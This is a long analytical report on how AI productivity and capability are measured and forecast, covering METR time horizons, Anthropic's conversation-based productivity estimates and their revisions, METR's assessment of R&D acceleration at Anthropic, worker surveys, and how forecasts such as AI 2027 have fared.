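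Some requests are impossible, such as when a researcher asks an agent to fix a bug in a system it has no permission to change, or to reproduce a result that was a fluke. METR tries to remove tasks like that, but a company's records contain many of them, and they have a surprisingly strong effect on an 80% horizon. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 71 minutes on possible tasks, but 15% of the requests it gets are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all requests, it has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones, which it does only on tasks of up to about 7 minutes. Its 80% horizon therefore falls tenfold, while its 50% horizon falls only to 6.6 hours. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon at all, even if it succeeded on every possible task.

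A fixed share of impossible requests would also produce the pattern in OpenAI's data, where the 50% horizon rises while the 80% horizon stays flat. But impossible requests can't easily account for everything, because with the same slope, about 40% of requests would have to be impossible to reduce a 40-hour horizon to 2.2 hours.

Selection affects short tasks in particular. A researcher with a ten-minute job often does it personally, because explaining it to an agent would take five minutes. The short tasks that researchers do give to an agent may be unusually tedious or puzzling, and the 80% horizon depends on these tasks.

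Ordinary differences in models, timing and task quality could together explain most of the gap that Naam found, but the gap still matters. A researcher loses just as much time when an agent fails because a file was missing as when it couldn't do the work. The internal figure is the better guide to what to hand over at OpenAI without planning to check on it, while METR's is the better measure of what the model can do when someone has set the task up properly.

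### Anthropic's 26%

Anthropic uses a different measure, estimating that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. To lead a task, Claude has to complete most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on ratings that Claude produced.

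The weighting keeps many small tasks from dominating the result. If Claude led nine one-hour tasks and a person did one 20-hour task, Claude would have led 90% of the tasks but 31% of the hours.

Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% could describe similar companies, because OpenAI's figure is a share of delegated tasks in one band and Anthropic's is a share of all its research and development. If OpenAI's researchers delegated half of their work and agents finished 46% of that alone, agents would have done 23% of the total. Anthropic's definition is also looser in one respect, because a task can count as led by Claude even if people supervised it. In Anthropic's example, Claude diagnoses a broken data pipeline, fixes it, tests the fix and asks an engineer whether to deploy it.

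The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably steeper than the growth in Claude's actual contribution, because a task counts only once Claude does most of it. If Claude's part in every task rose from 45% to 55%, the share of tasks counted as led by Claude would go from zero to 100%. Claude also rates its own work, so the rater shares the worker's blind spots. It may credit itself with a task whose hard part, such as noticing that the experiment was worth running, happened in an unrecorded conversation.

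### METR's look inside Anthropic

Outsiders can rarely check such estimates. Anthropic let METR try from August 12 to October 29. It gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers, but no access to the unreleased models themselves. METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, which is a more direct measure of output than any count of hours or tokens.

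Most of the METR staff involved concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's simpler summary that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before October 2025.

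The main calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across the benchmark tasks gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and that most fitted the data about equally well. METR said it wouldn't have been surprised by a result of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's progress had also been rather slow just before late 2025, which makes the later progress look faster.

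METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup. It guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speedup by October, but thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. One researcher had told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own work, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if it were true, it could be compatible with the company's overall speed doubling. If half of the time it takes to improve a model goes into work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half into training runs and decisions that go no faster, the whole process takes 54% of the time it used to (0.5 + 0.5/12), which makes it about 1.8 times as fast.

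Readers can't test most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster.

The parts that were released suggest that the details matter. In August, Anthropic stated in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it put the central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models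 Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

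## Anthropic's usage data: from minutes saved in chats to national productivity

OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal records cover people who build AI, who are not typical workers. Anthropic also has its customers' conversations with Claude, which deal with contracts, lesson plans and restaurant menus as well as software. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used 100,000 of these conversations to estimate how much time AI saves on a task and how much productivity would rise if the whole US economy used it. The estimated median time saving was 84%, and the estimated national gain was an extra 1.8 percentage points of growth in labour productivity (output per hour of work) each year for a decade. Within two months, Anthropic published corrections that lowered the national figure to between 0.6 and 1.2 percentage points, depending on which corrections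 one accepts.

### Two estimates for each conversation

The conversations came from free and paying users of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Nobody timed these users. Claude read each conversation and answered two questions about it. One was how many hours a competent professional would need for the same work, given the right skills, background and tools. The other was how many minutes the user had spent, including typing, reading, thinking and reviewing the answers. The saving is then:

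saving = 1 − time with AI / time without AI

Claude estimated that the average task would take a professional 1.4 hours. Users developed school curricula in 11 minutes instead of 4.5 hours, a saving of 96%. Compiling information from reports took about 95% less time, but checking diagnostic images took only 20% less, probably because experts already check them quickly.

Claude also matched each conversation to a task in O*NET, a US government database of each occupation's tasks. Anthropic multiplied the median time for each task by the occupation's average wage, so the 4.5-hour curriculum was worth $115 of a teacher's time. Across O*NET tasks, the median saving was 81%.

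Estimates based on chats can easily miss work done outside them. If the teacher spends another hour correcting the curriculum, the saving falls from 96% to 74%. Anthropic acknowledged this problem and noted that randomised trials had usually found smaller savings, such as 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and sometimes a loss. Those trials tested older models, which could explain part of the difference.

### How well Claude judges duration

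Anthropic first checked whether Claude's time estimates were consistent. It reworded the question about how long a professional would need and tried each version on 1,800 conversations. The answers correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 on a logarithmic scale. This rules out random guessing but not systematic bias, since a model that doubled every duration would also give consistent answers.

The harder check used 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects whose developers had recorded their own estimates and the time the work actually took. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only each task's title and description. On a logarithmic scale, its estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual times, which means they accounted for about 21% of the variation in task length. The developers' estimates had a correlation of 0.67 and accounted for about 45%. Claude was almost as good as the developers at ranking tasks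 from short to long, with a correlation of 0.44 against their 0.50. Giving Claude ten examples with known times barely improved its estimates.

Claude tended to overestimate how long short tasks take and underestimate long ones, and it overestimated more often than not. The check covered only software tasks, and only the time they take without AI. Anthropic had no recorded times for people working with Claude, so the estimates of those times remain untested.

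### Adding up tasks

To get a national figure, Anthropic relied on Hulten's theorem, a result in economics under which a small improvement in one activity raises total output in proportion to that activity's share of the economy. The total rise in labour productivity is the sum, over all tasks in all occupations, of:

W × S × ln(T₀/T₁)

W is the occupation's share of all US wages, S is the share of its working time spent on the task, and T₀ and T₁ are how long the task takes without and with AI. If an occupation earns 2% of all wages, spends a quarter of its time on a task and does it five times as fast with AI, the task contributes 0.02 × 0.25 × ln 5, or 0.8%. Spread over ten years, that is 0.08% a year.

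The wages come from government statistics, but Claude also estimated S. For example, it estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. The calculation assumes that within ten years everyone in the country who does a task will be using AI for it, that models don't improve in that time, and that businesses invest enough in equipment to keep up with the faster work. It counts no gain from tasks that were too rare in the sample to measure. Anthropic presents the 1.8% as the result of these assumptions, not as a forecast. That gain would roughly double the growth rate since 2019, and software developers alone would account for 19% of it.

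An extra 1.8% a year for ten years is 0.18 in the formula. At the median saving of 81%, ln(T₀/T₁) is 1.66, so the tasks Claude speeds up would have to make up about 11% of the country's working time, weighted by wages. The result is sensitive to Claude's estimates of how long tasks take without help. If every estimate were twice the true time, the median saving would be 62% instead of 81%, and the national gain would be about 1.05% a year.

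### One job, with checking and rework

Suppose a task takes up 10% of a worker's time, and AI cuts the time it takes by 80%. Before review and rework, AI saves 8% of the worker's time. If checking the results takes 15% of the task's original time and the worker has to redo 40% of them by hand, the task takes 20% + 15% + 40% = 75% of its original time. AI then saves a quarter of the time spent on the task, or 2.5% of the worker's time. GDPval also counts review and rework.

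Anthropic's formula gives a much larger gain for this job than 8%. An 80% saving makes the task five times as fast, so the formula gives 0.1 × ln 5 = 0.161, or about 17% more output. Someone who does the same work in 92% of the time is only about 9% more productive. The results differ because, for large speedups, the formula holds only if the worker still spends 10% of the week on the task and produces five times as much of it. That may be realistic for a programmer with a long list of features to build, but a lawyer who can draft letters five times as fast probably doesn't have five times as many to send.

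### The January 2026 revision

Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) repeated the calculation in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, using a million conversations from Claude.ai and a million records from Anthropic's API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Both samples again gave 1.8 points a year. The researchers then corrected for failed tasks and for tasks that depend on one another.

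For the first correction, Appel and colleagues had Claude judge whether each conversation had succeeded, then multiplied each task's ln(T₀/T₁) by its success rate. On Claude.ai, success rates ranged from 70% for requests that needed less than a high-school education to 66% for college-level ones, so the national gain fell by a third, to 1.2 points. With API data, where success rates were lower, it fell to 1.0.

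The second correction deals with the lawyer's letters. Appel and colleagues used a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is 1, the original formula applies. When it is below 1, the tasks are complements, so the ones AI doesn't speed up hold back the whole job, as when a teacher prepares lessons faster but still has to teach them. The speedup for an occupation is:

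occupation speedup = (sum of S × Aᵖ)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

A is the speedup of each task, or 1 if AI doesn't help. At σ = 0.5, p is −1, and the job in the example speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.9 + 0.1/5) = 1/0.92, a gain of about 9%. This is exactly the gain of a worker who does the same mix of work in less time, and about half the gain under the original formula. The national estimates shrink by a similar proportion.

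| Extra productivity growth, points a year | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Original method (σ = 1) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Adjusted for success | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Tasks are complements (σ = 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Both corrections | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Tasks are substitutes (σ = 1.5) | 2.2 | 2.6 |

In the example, where 60% of results are usable, multiplying by the success rate lowers the formula's gain from 0.161 to 0.097. Counting the checking and rework lowers it much further, to 0.1 × ln(1/0.75), or 0.029. The success rate alone would be enough if people knew in advance which parts of their work AI would get right and did the rest themselves, a case Appel and colleagues say their method fits. But people often find out only after spending time on the attempt. If checking and rework reduced the gain on every task in the national estimate by the same proportion as in the example, the original 1.8 points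 would fall to about 0.3.

The cutoff for including a task affects the estimate more than either correction does. According to a footnote in the January report, Appel and colleagues counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations. If they had included tasks that appeared as few as 15 times, the gain would have been about 5 points a year. They chose the cutoff because it reproduced the earlier 1.8, so the agreement between the two studies is not independent confirmation. The formula assumes that every American worker who does a task above the cutoff gets the full saving, regardless of how many conversations involved that task. Without a cutoff, a larger sample will therefore nearly always produce a larger national gain.

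Appel and colleagues also compared success with task length, much as METR does. In the API data, success fell from about 60% on tasks under an hour to about 45% on tasks over five hours, and the fitted line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. The line for Claude.ai would cross 50% at about 19 hours, far beyond most of the data. Chat users choose which tasks to bring, and they can break a long job into steps and correct Claude after each one, so the 19-hour figure is weak evidence of what Claude could do alone.

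### Later reports

Anthropic's later reports are more useful for learning who uses Claude than for estimating national productivity. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that personal use had grown from 35% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to 42% in February, while coursework had fallen from 19% to 12%. Less than half of the conversations were for work in either month. The estimated time a person would need without AI had also fallen, by about two minutes. Anthropic still matches personal requests to occupations, so a family's meal plan can count as a sample of a cook's work.

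People who had used Claude for at least six months were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. The gap was still about 4 points after Anthropic controlled for the task, the model and the user's country. If people get better at using Claude with practice, success rates and savings could rise even if the models don't improve. But people who gave up on Claude early are missing from the six-month group, so the gap may just reflect that Claude suited the remaining users from the start.

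By June, so much work had moved from chats to agents that Anthropic (2026) said chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people use AI. The median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of messages, while the median session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a single human prompt. That makes the time a user spent harder to estimate, because a user could spend two minutes or two hours reading after one message. Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 people and linked their answers to their usage. Of these, 86% said AI had made them faster and 69% said it had improved the quality of their work. These are shares of users, so they can't be converted into hours. Thirty percent of respondents had computer and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers.

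The time people spend checking AI output, which is missing from these estimates, could become large. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees built tools to monitor the agents instead. Wilmers and colleagues also measured output directly and found that Anthropic was producing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts. Output counts have their own problems, especially for code, but they don't require anyone to guess how long the work would have taken without AI.

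Anthropic has since built a broader model of the US economy in 2030, *Scenarios for our Economic Future*. It divides jobs into tasks that AI doesn't affect, helps with or automates, and adds new tasks that AI creates, which the 2025 formula left out. Readers enter their own expectations about capability and adoption, so the results depend on those expectations as well as on any measured savings.

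### METR's coding transcripts

METR tried a similar method on its own staff as a cheaper alternative to its trials. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven technical staff produced in January. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold (a 33% saving) for one person to 13-fold (92%) for another.

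METR defined useful work more strictly than Anthropic did. One model summarised the transcripts, and another estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce only the results the user had accepted. The estimate excluded failed or abandoned work, setting up agents, and fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced.

To estimate the time people spent working with AI, METR divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person typed at least one message. Someone who writes to an agent at 9:02 and again at 9:37 is counted as working for 20 minutes. That is about right if they were at lunch in between, but if they were reading the agent's code, it leaves out most of that reading. A window with messages to several agents counts only once, so the measure reflects the benefit of running agents in parallel. The person with the 13-fold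 saving ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

METR compared the model's estimates with 34 human ones. They typically differed by a factor of two to three, with the model's usually higher, and the correlation was 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. This isn't comparable with Claude's 0.46 on the software tasks, because METR's staff had also estimated the times instead of measuring them. Several staff members also estimated their own daily speedups, all lower than the transcript estimates. Since developers in METR's first trial had overestimated how much AI helped them, the even higher transcript estimates are probably too high.

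METR treats the results as a soft upper limit on productivity gains, mainly because people use agents for things they wouldn't otherwise do. Without AI, one staff member would have skipped about 3.5 of eight code changes, which made up about 47% of the estimated time to do all eight unaided. If those changes had no value, a fourfold time saving would amount to a productivity gain of about 2.1-fold.

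People also do work that AI doesn't speed up. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding, four times as fast as without AI, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the coding would have taken 16 hours and the whole day's work 20, so the researcher is 2.5 times as productive. But this assumes there is enough coding to fill the four hours. If the researcher used to have four hours of coding a day and now finishes it in one, the same work takes five hours instead of eight, and the gain is only 1.6-fold. The two versions of Anthropic's national estimate differ in the same way.

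### Perplexity's matched tasks

Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, compared two products from the AI company Perplexity: Search, which answers questions, and Computer, an agent that carries out tasks. They estimated that Computer cut the average time for a task from 269 minutes to 36 (87%) and its cost by 94%. Perplexity has a commercial interest in this result because it sells the agent. It also supplied all the data and employs three of the four authors, as PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* points out. Yang, the lead author, is at Harvard.

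The study's main strength is that it matches sessions by user and request. People usually give harder jobs to an agent than to a search tool, which would distort a simple comparison, so Yang and colleagues found 10,000 pairs of sessions in which the same user started with nearly identical requests to Computer and Search. Computer worked for 26 minutes on average, and Search for 33 seconds.

But nobody observed how long people took to finish the job after using Search. The researchers listed the agent's actions other than research, such as editing a file, and estimated how long each would take an experienced person. The 36 minutes for Computer are the agent's 26 minutes plus an assumed ten for a person to give instructions and supervise. A language model's estimates were similar to those based on actions. In 25 interviews, users claimed that Computer was 5 to 300 times as fast as their old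 methods, a range too wide to confirm much.

Under the earlier example's assumptions about checking and rework, checking would take 40 minutes and redoing 40% of the results would take an average of 108 minutes. With the agent's 26 minutes, the total is 174 minutes, and the saving falls from 87% to 35%. Yang, in an article also called *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, describes the magnitudes as approximate and notes that Computer would still save time on average if supervision took more than 20 times as long as assumed. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that Computer saves time on these tasks, unless the estimate of 269 minutes is several times too high.

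The study's measure of quality is weaker. Users showed dissatisfaction in their next message after 1.3% of requests to Computer and 2.9% of requests to Search. PPC Land notes that a user who accepts a polished but wrong report counts as satisfied. The users were also early adopters who chose to try an agent in its first three months.

### Hours that workers report saving

Surveys of workers find far smaller savings. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) calculated the average time saved on 156 work tasks, each chosen by at least 30 respondents. The mean was 1.9%. The largest saving was 11.8%, for problem-solving and data analysis. Ten tasks took longer with AI, mainly those involving physical coordination or customer complaints.

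Time savings of 84% in a chat and 1.9% in a survey can both be right. Someone who uses Claude for one 90-minute work task a week and saves 84% of that time gains about 76 minutes, or 3% of a 40-hour week. After subtracting time for checking and rework at the rates used above, the gain is 26 minutes, or about 1%. Chat data include only tasks people chose to use AI for, while a survey of work can also include tasks for which they hardly use it.

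Anthropic's method also compares every user with a competent professional, so it underestimates the time saved by a novice who would have taken three times as long and overestimates the time saved by an expert who already works quickly. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, workers with 20 years' more experience saved 1.92 percentage points less, a gap as large as the average saving. Occupation probably matters even more. Scientists told Codreanu and colleagues that they saved nearly seven hours a week, which would be about 17% of a 40-hour week, but scientists do more of the analysis and writing that AI speeds up than most people do.

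Workers who report their own savings may also leave out the time their colleagues lose. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of people who use coding agents, asked separately about colleagues' work. Of the 299 people who answered, 55% said they had to deal with material they suspected was AI-generated, which took a mean of 1.6 hours a week. If ten colleagues each save five hours with their own agents but lose 1.6 hours to one another's output, the team saves 34 hours, but their individual savings would add up to 50 in a survey. When people described what they lost time to in their own work with agents, 49% of the answers mentioned wrong or poor output and 18% mentioned checking.

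Payroll records don't rely on workers' memories, but they show only the hours an employer pays for. An accountant who saves three hours a week and spends them on another client is still recorded as working 40 hours. The saving would show up only if the firm cut hours or hired fewer people, and both can happen for reasons unrelated to AI.

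## Forecasts built on the time-horizon trend, and how they have fared

Several forecasts of AI progress for 2026 can now be checked, and most of them started from METR's time horizon. To turn a horizon into a date, a forecaster chooses a starting value, a doubling time, a target task length and a required success rate, and different choices can move the date by years. Forecasts made around the start of 2026 mostly turned out too low, while a well-known scenario from 2025, which assumed faster and faster growth, predicted more progress than has occurred on most measures.

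### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon doubles at a steady pace, the wait until it reaches a target is:

wait = doubling time × log₂(target / starting horizon)

Suppose the 50% horizon is 40 hours, about the work week that Faisal reports from METR's November results, and doubles every 3.6 months. A work-month of 167 hours is 4.2 times as long, so the horizon would reach it after 2.06 doublings, or 7.4 months, around the start of July 2027.

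| Starting horizon | Target | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 167 hours (work-month) | 7.4 months | 14.4 months |
| 40 hours | 2,000 hours (work-year) | 20.3 months | 39.5 months |
| 4 hours | 167 hours | 19.4 months | 37.7 months |
| 12 minutes | 40 hours (work week) | 27.5 months | 53.5 months |

The four-hour start is the earlier rough estimate of the best models' 80% horizon. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% therefore adds a year at the faster pace and nearly two years at the slower one. The 12-minute start is Naam's figure for the 80% horizon inside OpenAI on September 1, 2026. From there, agents would reach a horizon of one work week in December 2028 at the faster pace or February 2031 at the slower one.

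An error in the starting value shifts every forecast date by the same amount. ErnestScribbler found that horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or 4.3 months at the faster pace. An error in the doubling time shifts later dates more. If the assumed doubling time is 10% too short, a horizon of one work-month arrives three weeks later than forecast, and a horizon of one work-year arrives two months later.

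Some forecasters assume that each doubling takes less time than the one before, on the reasoning that going from one month to two requires fewer new skills than going from one hour to two. If the next doubling takes a time D and each later one takes a fraction r of the time before it, the wait for n doublings is:

wait = D × (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

With D at 3.6 months and r at 0.9, the work-year is 16 months away instead of 20. However large n becomes, the total never exceeds 3.6/0.1 = 36 months, so the formula gives an infinite horizon within three years, meaning that agents would by then manage any task a person could, however long. The steady and accelerating curves reach the work-month only 12 days apart. METR's measurements are much too noisy to distinguish them that early, although they lead to completely different predictions for 2029.

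The choice of target horizon is just as uncertain. Cotra doubts that the longest targets mean much, because few software projects are a single year-long task in the way that fixing a bug is a single one-hour task. Most consist of shorter pieces that several people could do in parallel. If agents could consistently do 80-hour pieces, other agents might divide up the work and keep the records, so nobody would need a model with a one-year horizon. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

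Reliability is another obstacle. A project that takes one work-year contains 25 pieces of 80 hours each. An agent with an independent 80% chance of completing each piece would complete all 25 about once in 265 tries. It would need about a 97% chance on each piece to have even odds of completing the project, unless someone caught the failures along the way.

### The main forecasts

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, made the simplest forecast. It extrapolated the trend and predicted that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month. The horizon was about an hour in early 2025, and it would have to double 7.4 times to reach a work-month. Doubling every seven months, it would get there in the middle of 2029. The November 2026 figures bring that date forward by two years, mainly because the horizon has been doubling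 almost twice as fast.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over all coding at a leading company and progresses to superintelligence, far beyond the best human experts, during 2027. It assumes that the time horizon's doubling time shrinks and that AI coders speed up the research that produces the next models. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 was only their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. For example, someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and each later year a smaller chance can consider 2027 the most likely year and still think it will probably take longer.

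The same group, the AI Futures Project, now has a computer model that it updates every few months. One milestone it forecasts is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four and lowered the 80% time horizon required for the milestone from three years to one.

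The steady-doubling formula shows roughly how much each change matters when applied to Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, which was about 1 hour 10 minutes in February 2026. Under the old assumptions, the wait is 68 months. Four-month doublings shorten it to 49 months, and also lowering the target shortens it to 43. That wait would end in September 2029, still more than a year after Kokotajlo's median. The forecasting model gets to mid-2028 because it doesn't assume steady doubling.

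By August the group had become less happy with basing forecasts on the time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. The simple version of this method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2, that its excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder required an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

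Uplift is also hard to measure. Starting the model from Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, which comes from METR's second developer trial, moves the date to spring 2030. Starting it from 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, moves the date to September 2027. The group also tried anchoring its model to AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. The three forecasters still disagreed, with overall medians for the Automated Coder of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would take until after October 2070.

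In *The Customer Is the Builder* (October 2026), Malo, Yu and Qiu used the trend to ask when companies might build their own software instead of buying it. They fitted straight lines to the logarithm of METR's horizons, excluding any above 16 hours, and extended the lines to find when horizons would reach a workday, a work week, a work-month and a work-year. The best models' horizons at 50% success were already longer than a workday.

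| Target | Success rate | Trend since 2023 | Trend since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work week | 50% | December 2026 | November 2027 |
| Work-month | 50% | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| Work-month | 80% | September 2028 | August 2030 |
| Work-year | 80% | January 2030 | August 2032 |

Their interval for when AI agents reach a 50% time horizon of one work-month runs from April 2027 to February 2028 on the faster trend. The interval accounts only for which models they included. METR's tasks and human times are also uncertain, so the real uncertainty is larger. They call the dates an extrapolation, not a forecast of when customers will stop buying software.

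Malo and colleagues also tested the method on past models. They fitted a trend to leading models released before February 2025 and compared it with the next eight leading models. All eight had longer horizons than the trend predicted, by a median factor of 3.6. At a seven-month doubling time, that is about 13 months of progress.

### Predictions for the end of 2026

In mid-January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance of falling between 15 and 40 hours. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised that a little in case the recent speedup was real. METR's November figure of about 40 hours is at the top of her 60% range.

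Cotra gave up on this forecast within seven weeks. Of the 19 software tasks estimated at more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably. In March, Cotra guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. This was a bigger miss in doublings than the January forecast, whose median was 0.7 doublings too low, because 100 hours is 1.3 doublings above 40 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, even a horizon of 40 hours in September would grow to only about 80 hours by the end of December.

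METR's own staff were also too cautious. In an informal poll in late 2025, ten of them gave an average probability of 29% that the horizon would pass 32 hours by the end of 2026, and twelve gave an average of 68% that it would pass 16 hours. Both seem to have happened. The Brier score measures a forecast's error as the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. If both events did happen, the 16-hour forecast scores (1 − 0.68)² = 0.10 and the 32-hour forecast scores 0.50. One surprise doesn't make someone a bad forecaster, since events with a 29% chance should happen 29% of the time. To pass 32 hours, the horizon had to double about every 3.7 months from the best result then published, 2 hours 42 minutes, which is close to the actual pace.

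Others expected the pace to slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argued that companies had made rapid gains by spending more on reinforcement learning while it was still a small part of their computing bill. Once it became a large part, they could no longer increase it tenfold at a time, so the horizon's growth would begin to slow in 2026 and return to seven-month doublings in 2027. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025, it would have reached 17.5 hours a year later, less than half of what METR found. A slowdown could still come in 2027. A commenter on the post pointed out that the 80% horizon already seemed to have returned to its earlier, slower trend.

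The same post made a less noticed guess that may have missed by more. It suggested that a horizon of about six months would probably be enough to double the speed of research inside AI companies, and that models would reach that horizon in early 2028 if the fast pace lasted through 2027. METR estimated that Anthropic was already progressing twice as fast in October 2026. METR's November results put the horizon of the best models released by then at about a week. If both estimates are right, the speedup came at about one twenty-fifth of the suggested horizon, although AI was probably not its only cause. Forecasters who predict the horizon correctly may therefore still be far off about what happens when models reach it.

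Malo and colleagues forecast that AI agents would reach a time horizon of one work week in December 2026 on the faster trend, or November 2027 on the slower one. GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly reached it, came out in September 2026, about three months before the first date and 14 months before the second.

All of these grades depend on a November figure that METR derived mostly from estimated human times. If the true horizon differs from 40 hours by up to ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, it could be from 17 to 92 hours. A horizon of 17 hours would mean that Cotra's January median was too high and the METR staff were right to doubt 32 hours, while 92 hours would make Cotra's March guess nearly perfect. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the title of their report that capabilities are getting harder to measure, so forecasts for 2027 will be harder to grade too.

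### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* made many numerical predictions, which makes it easier to grade than most scenarios. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February how fast each quantity was changing relative to the scenario, and found that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, events the scenario places 21 months after its publication in April 2025 would take 32 months. The period from full coding automation to superintelligence, which fills 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75% in July as more data arrived, and the August update put it at 70 to 90%. Both helped write the scenario, so they are grading their own work, though all their estimates show slower progress than the scenario predicted.

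The time horizon was one of the weaker predictions in *AI 2027*. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that the model's 80% time horizon was 25 minutes. A commenter noted that the scenario's accelerating curve required four hours by the end of that year. According to Malo and colleagues, a model released in April 2026 reached 3.1 hours. At the recent pace, the best models would have passed four hours in about June 2026, roughly half a year late.

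Naam compares the scenario with work inside companies and finds a much larger error. The scenario's 80% horizon is 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's. As with Naam's other comparisons, much of that gap probably comes from differences between benchmark tasks and internal requests, but the scenario was meant to describe what AI does inside a company.

On another measure, events are ahead of the scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. They got this figure, about 2^0.8, from METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before and its guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the change. The scenario doesn't reach a 1.7-fold speedup until five months later. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large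 by November.

### The cost test

A forecast of the horizon says when an agent could do a task, but an employer also has to save money by using it. With one attempt per task, the agent saves money under the same condition as on GDPval:

agent cost + supervision cost < success rate × human cost

Suppose an engineer costs $120 an hour. A task that takes the engineer a 40-hour week costs $4,800. If an agent's attempt costs $200, supervision takes six hours ($720) and half the attempts succeed, the employer spends $920 to save $2,400 on average, which is clearly worthwhile. A 12-minute task costs $24 by hand. If an attempt costs $1, instructing the agent and checking its work take ten minutes ($20) and 80% of attempts succeed, the employer spends $21 to save $19.20 on average. The agent isn't worth using on the short task, even though it is more reliable there.

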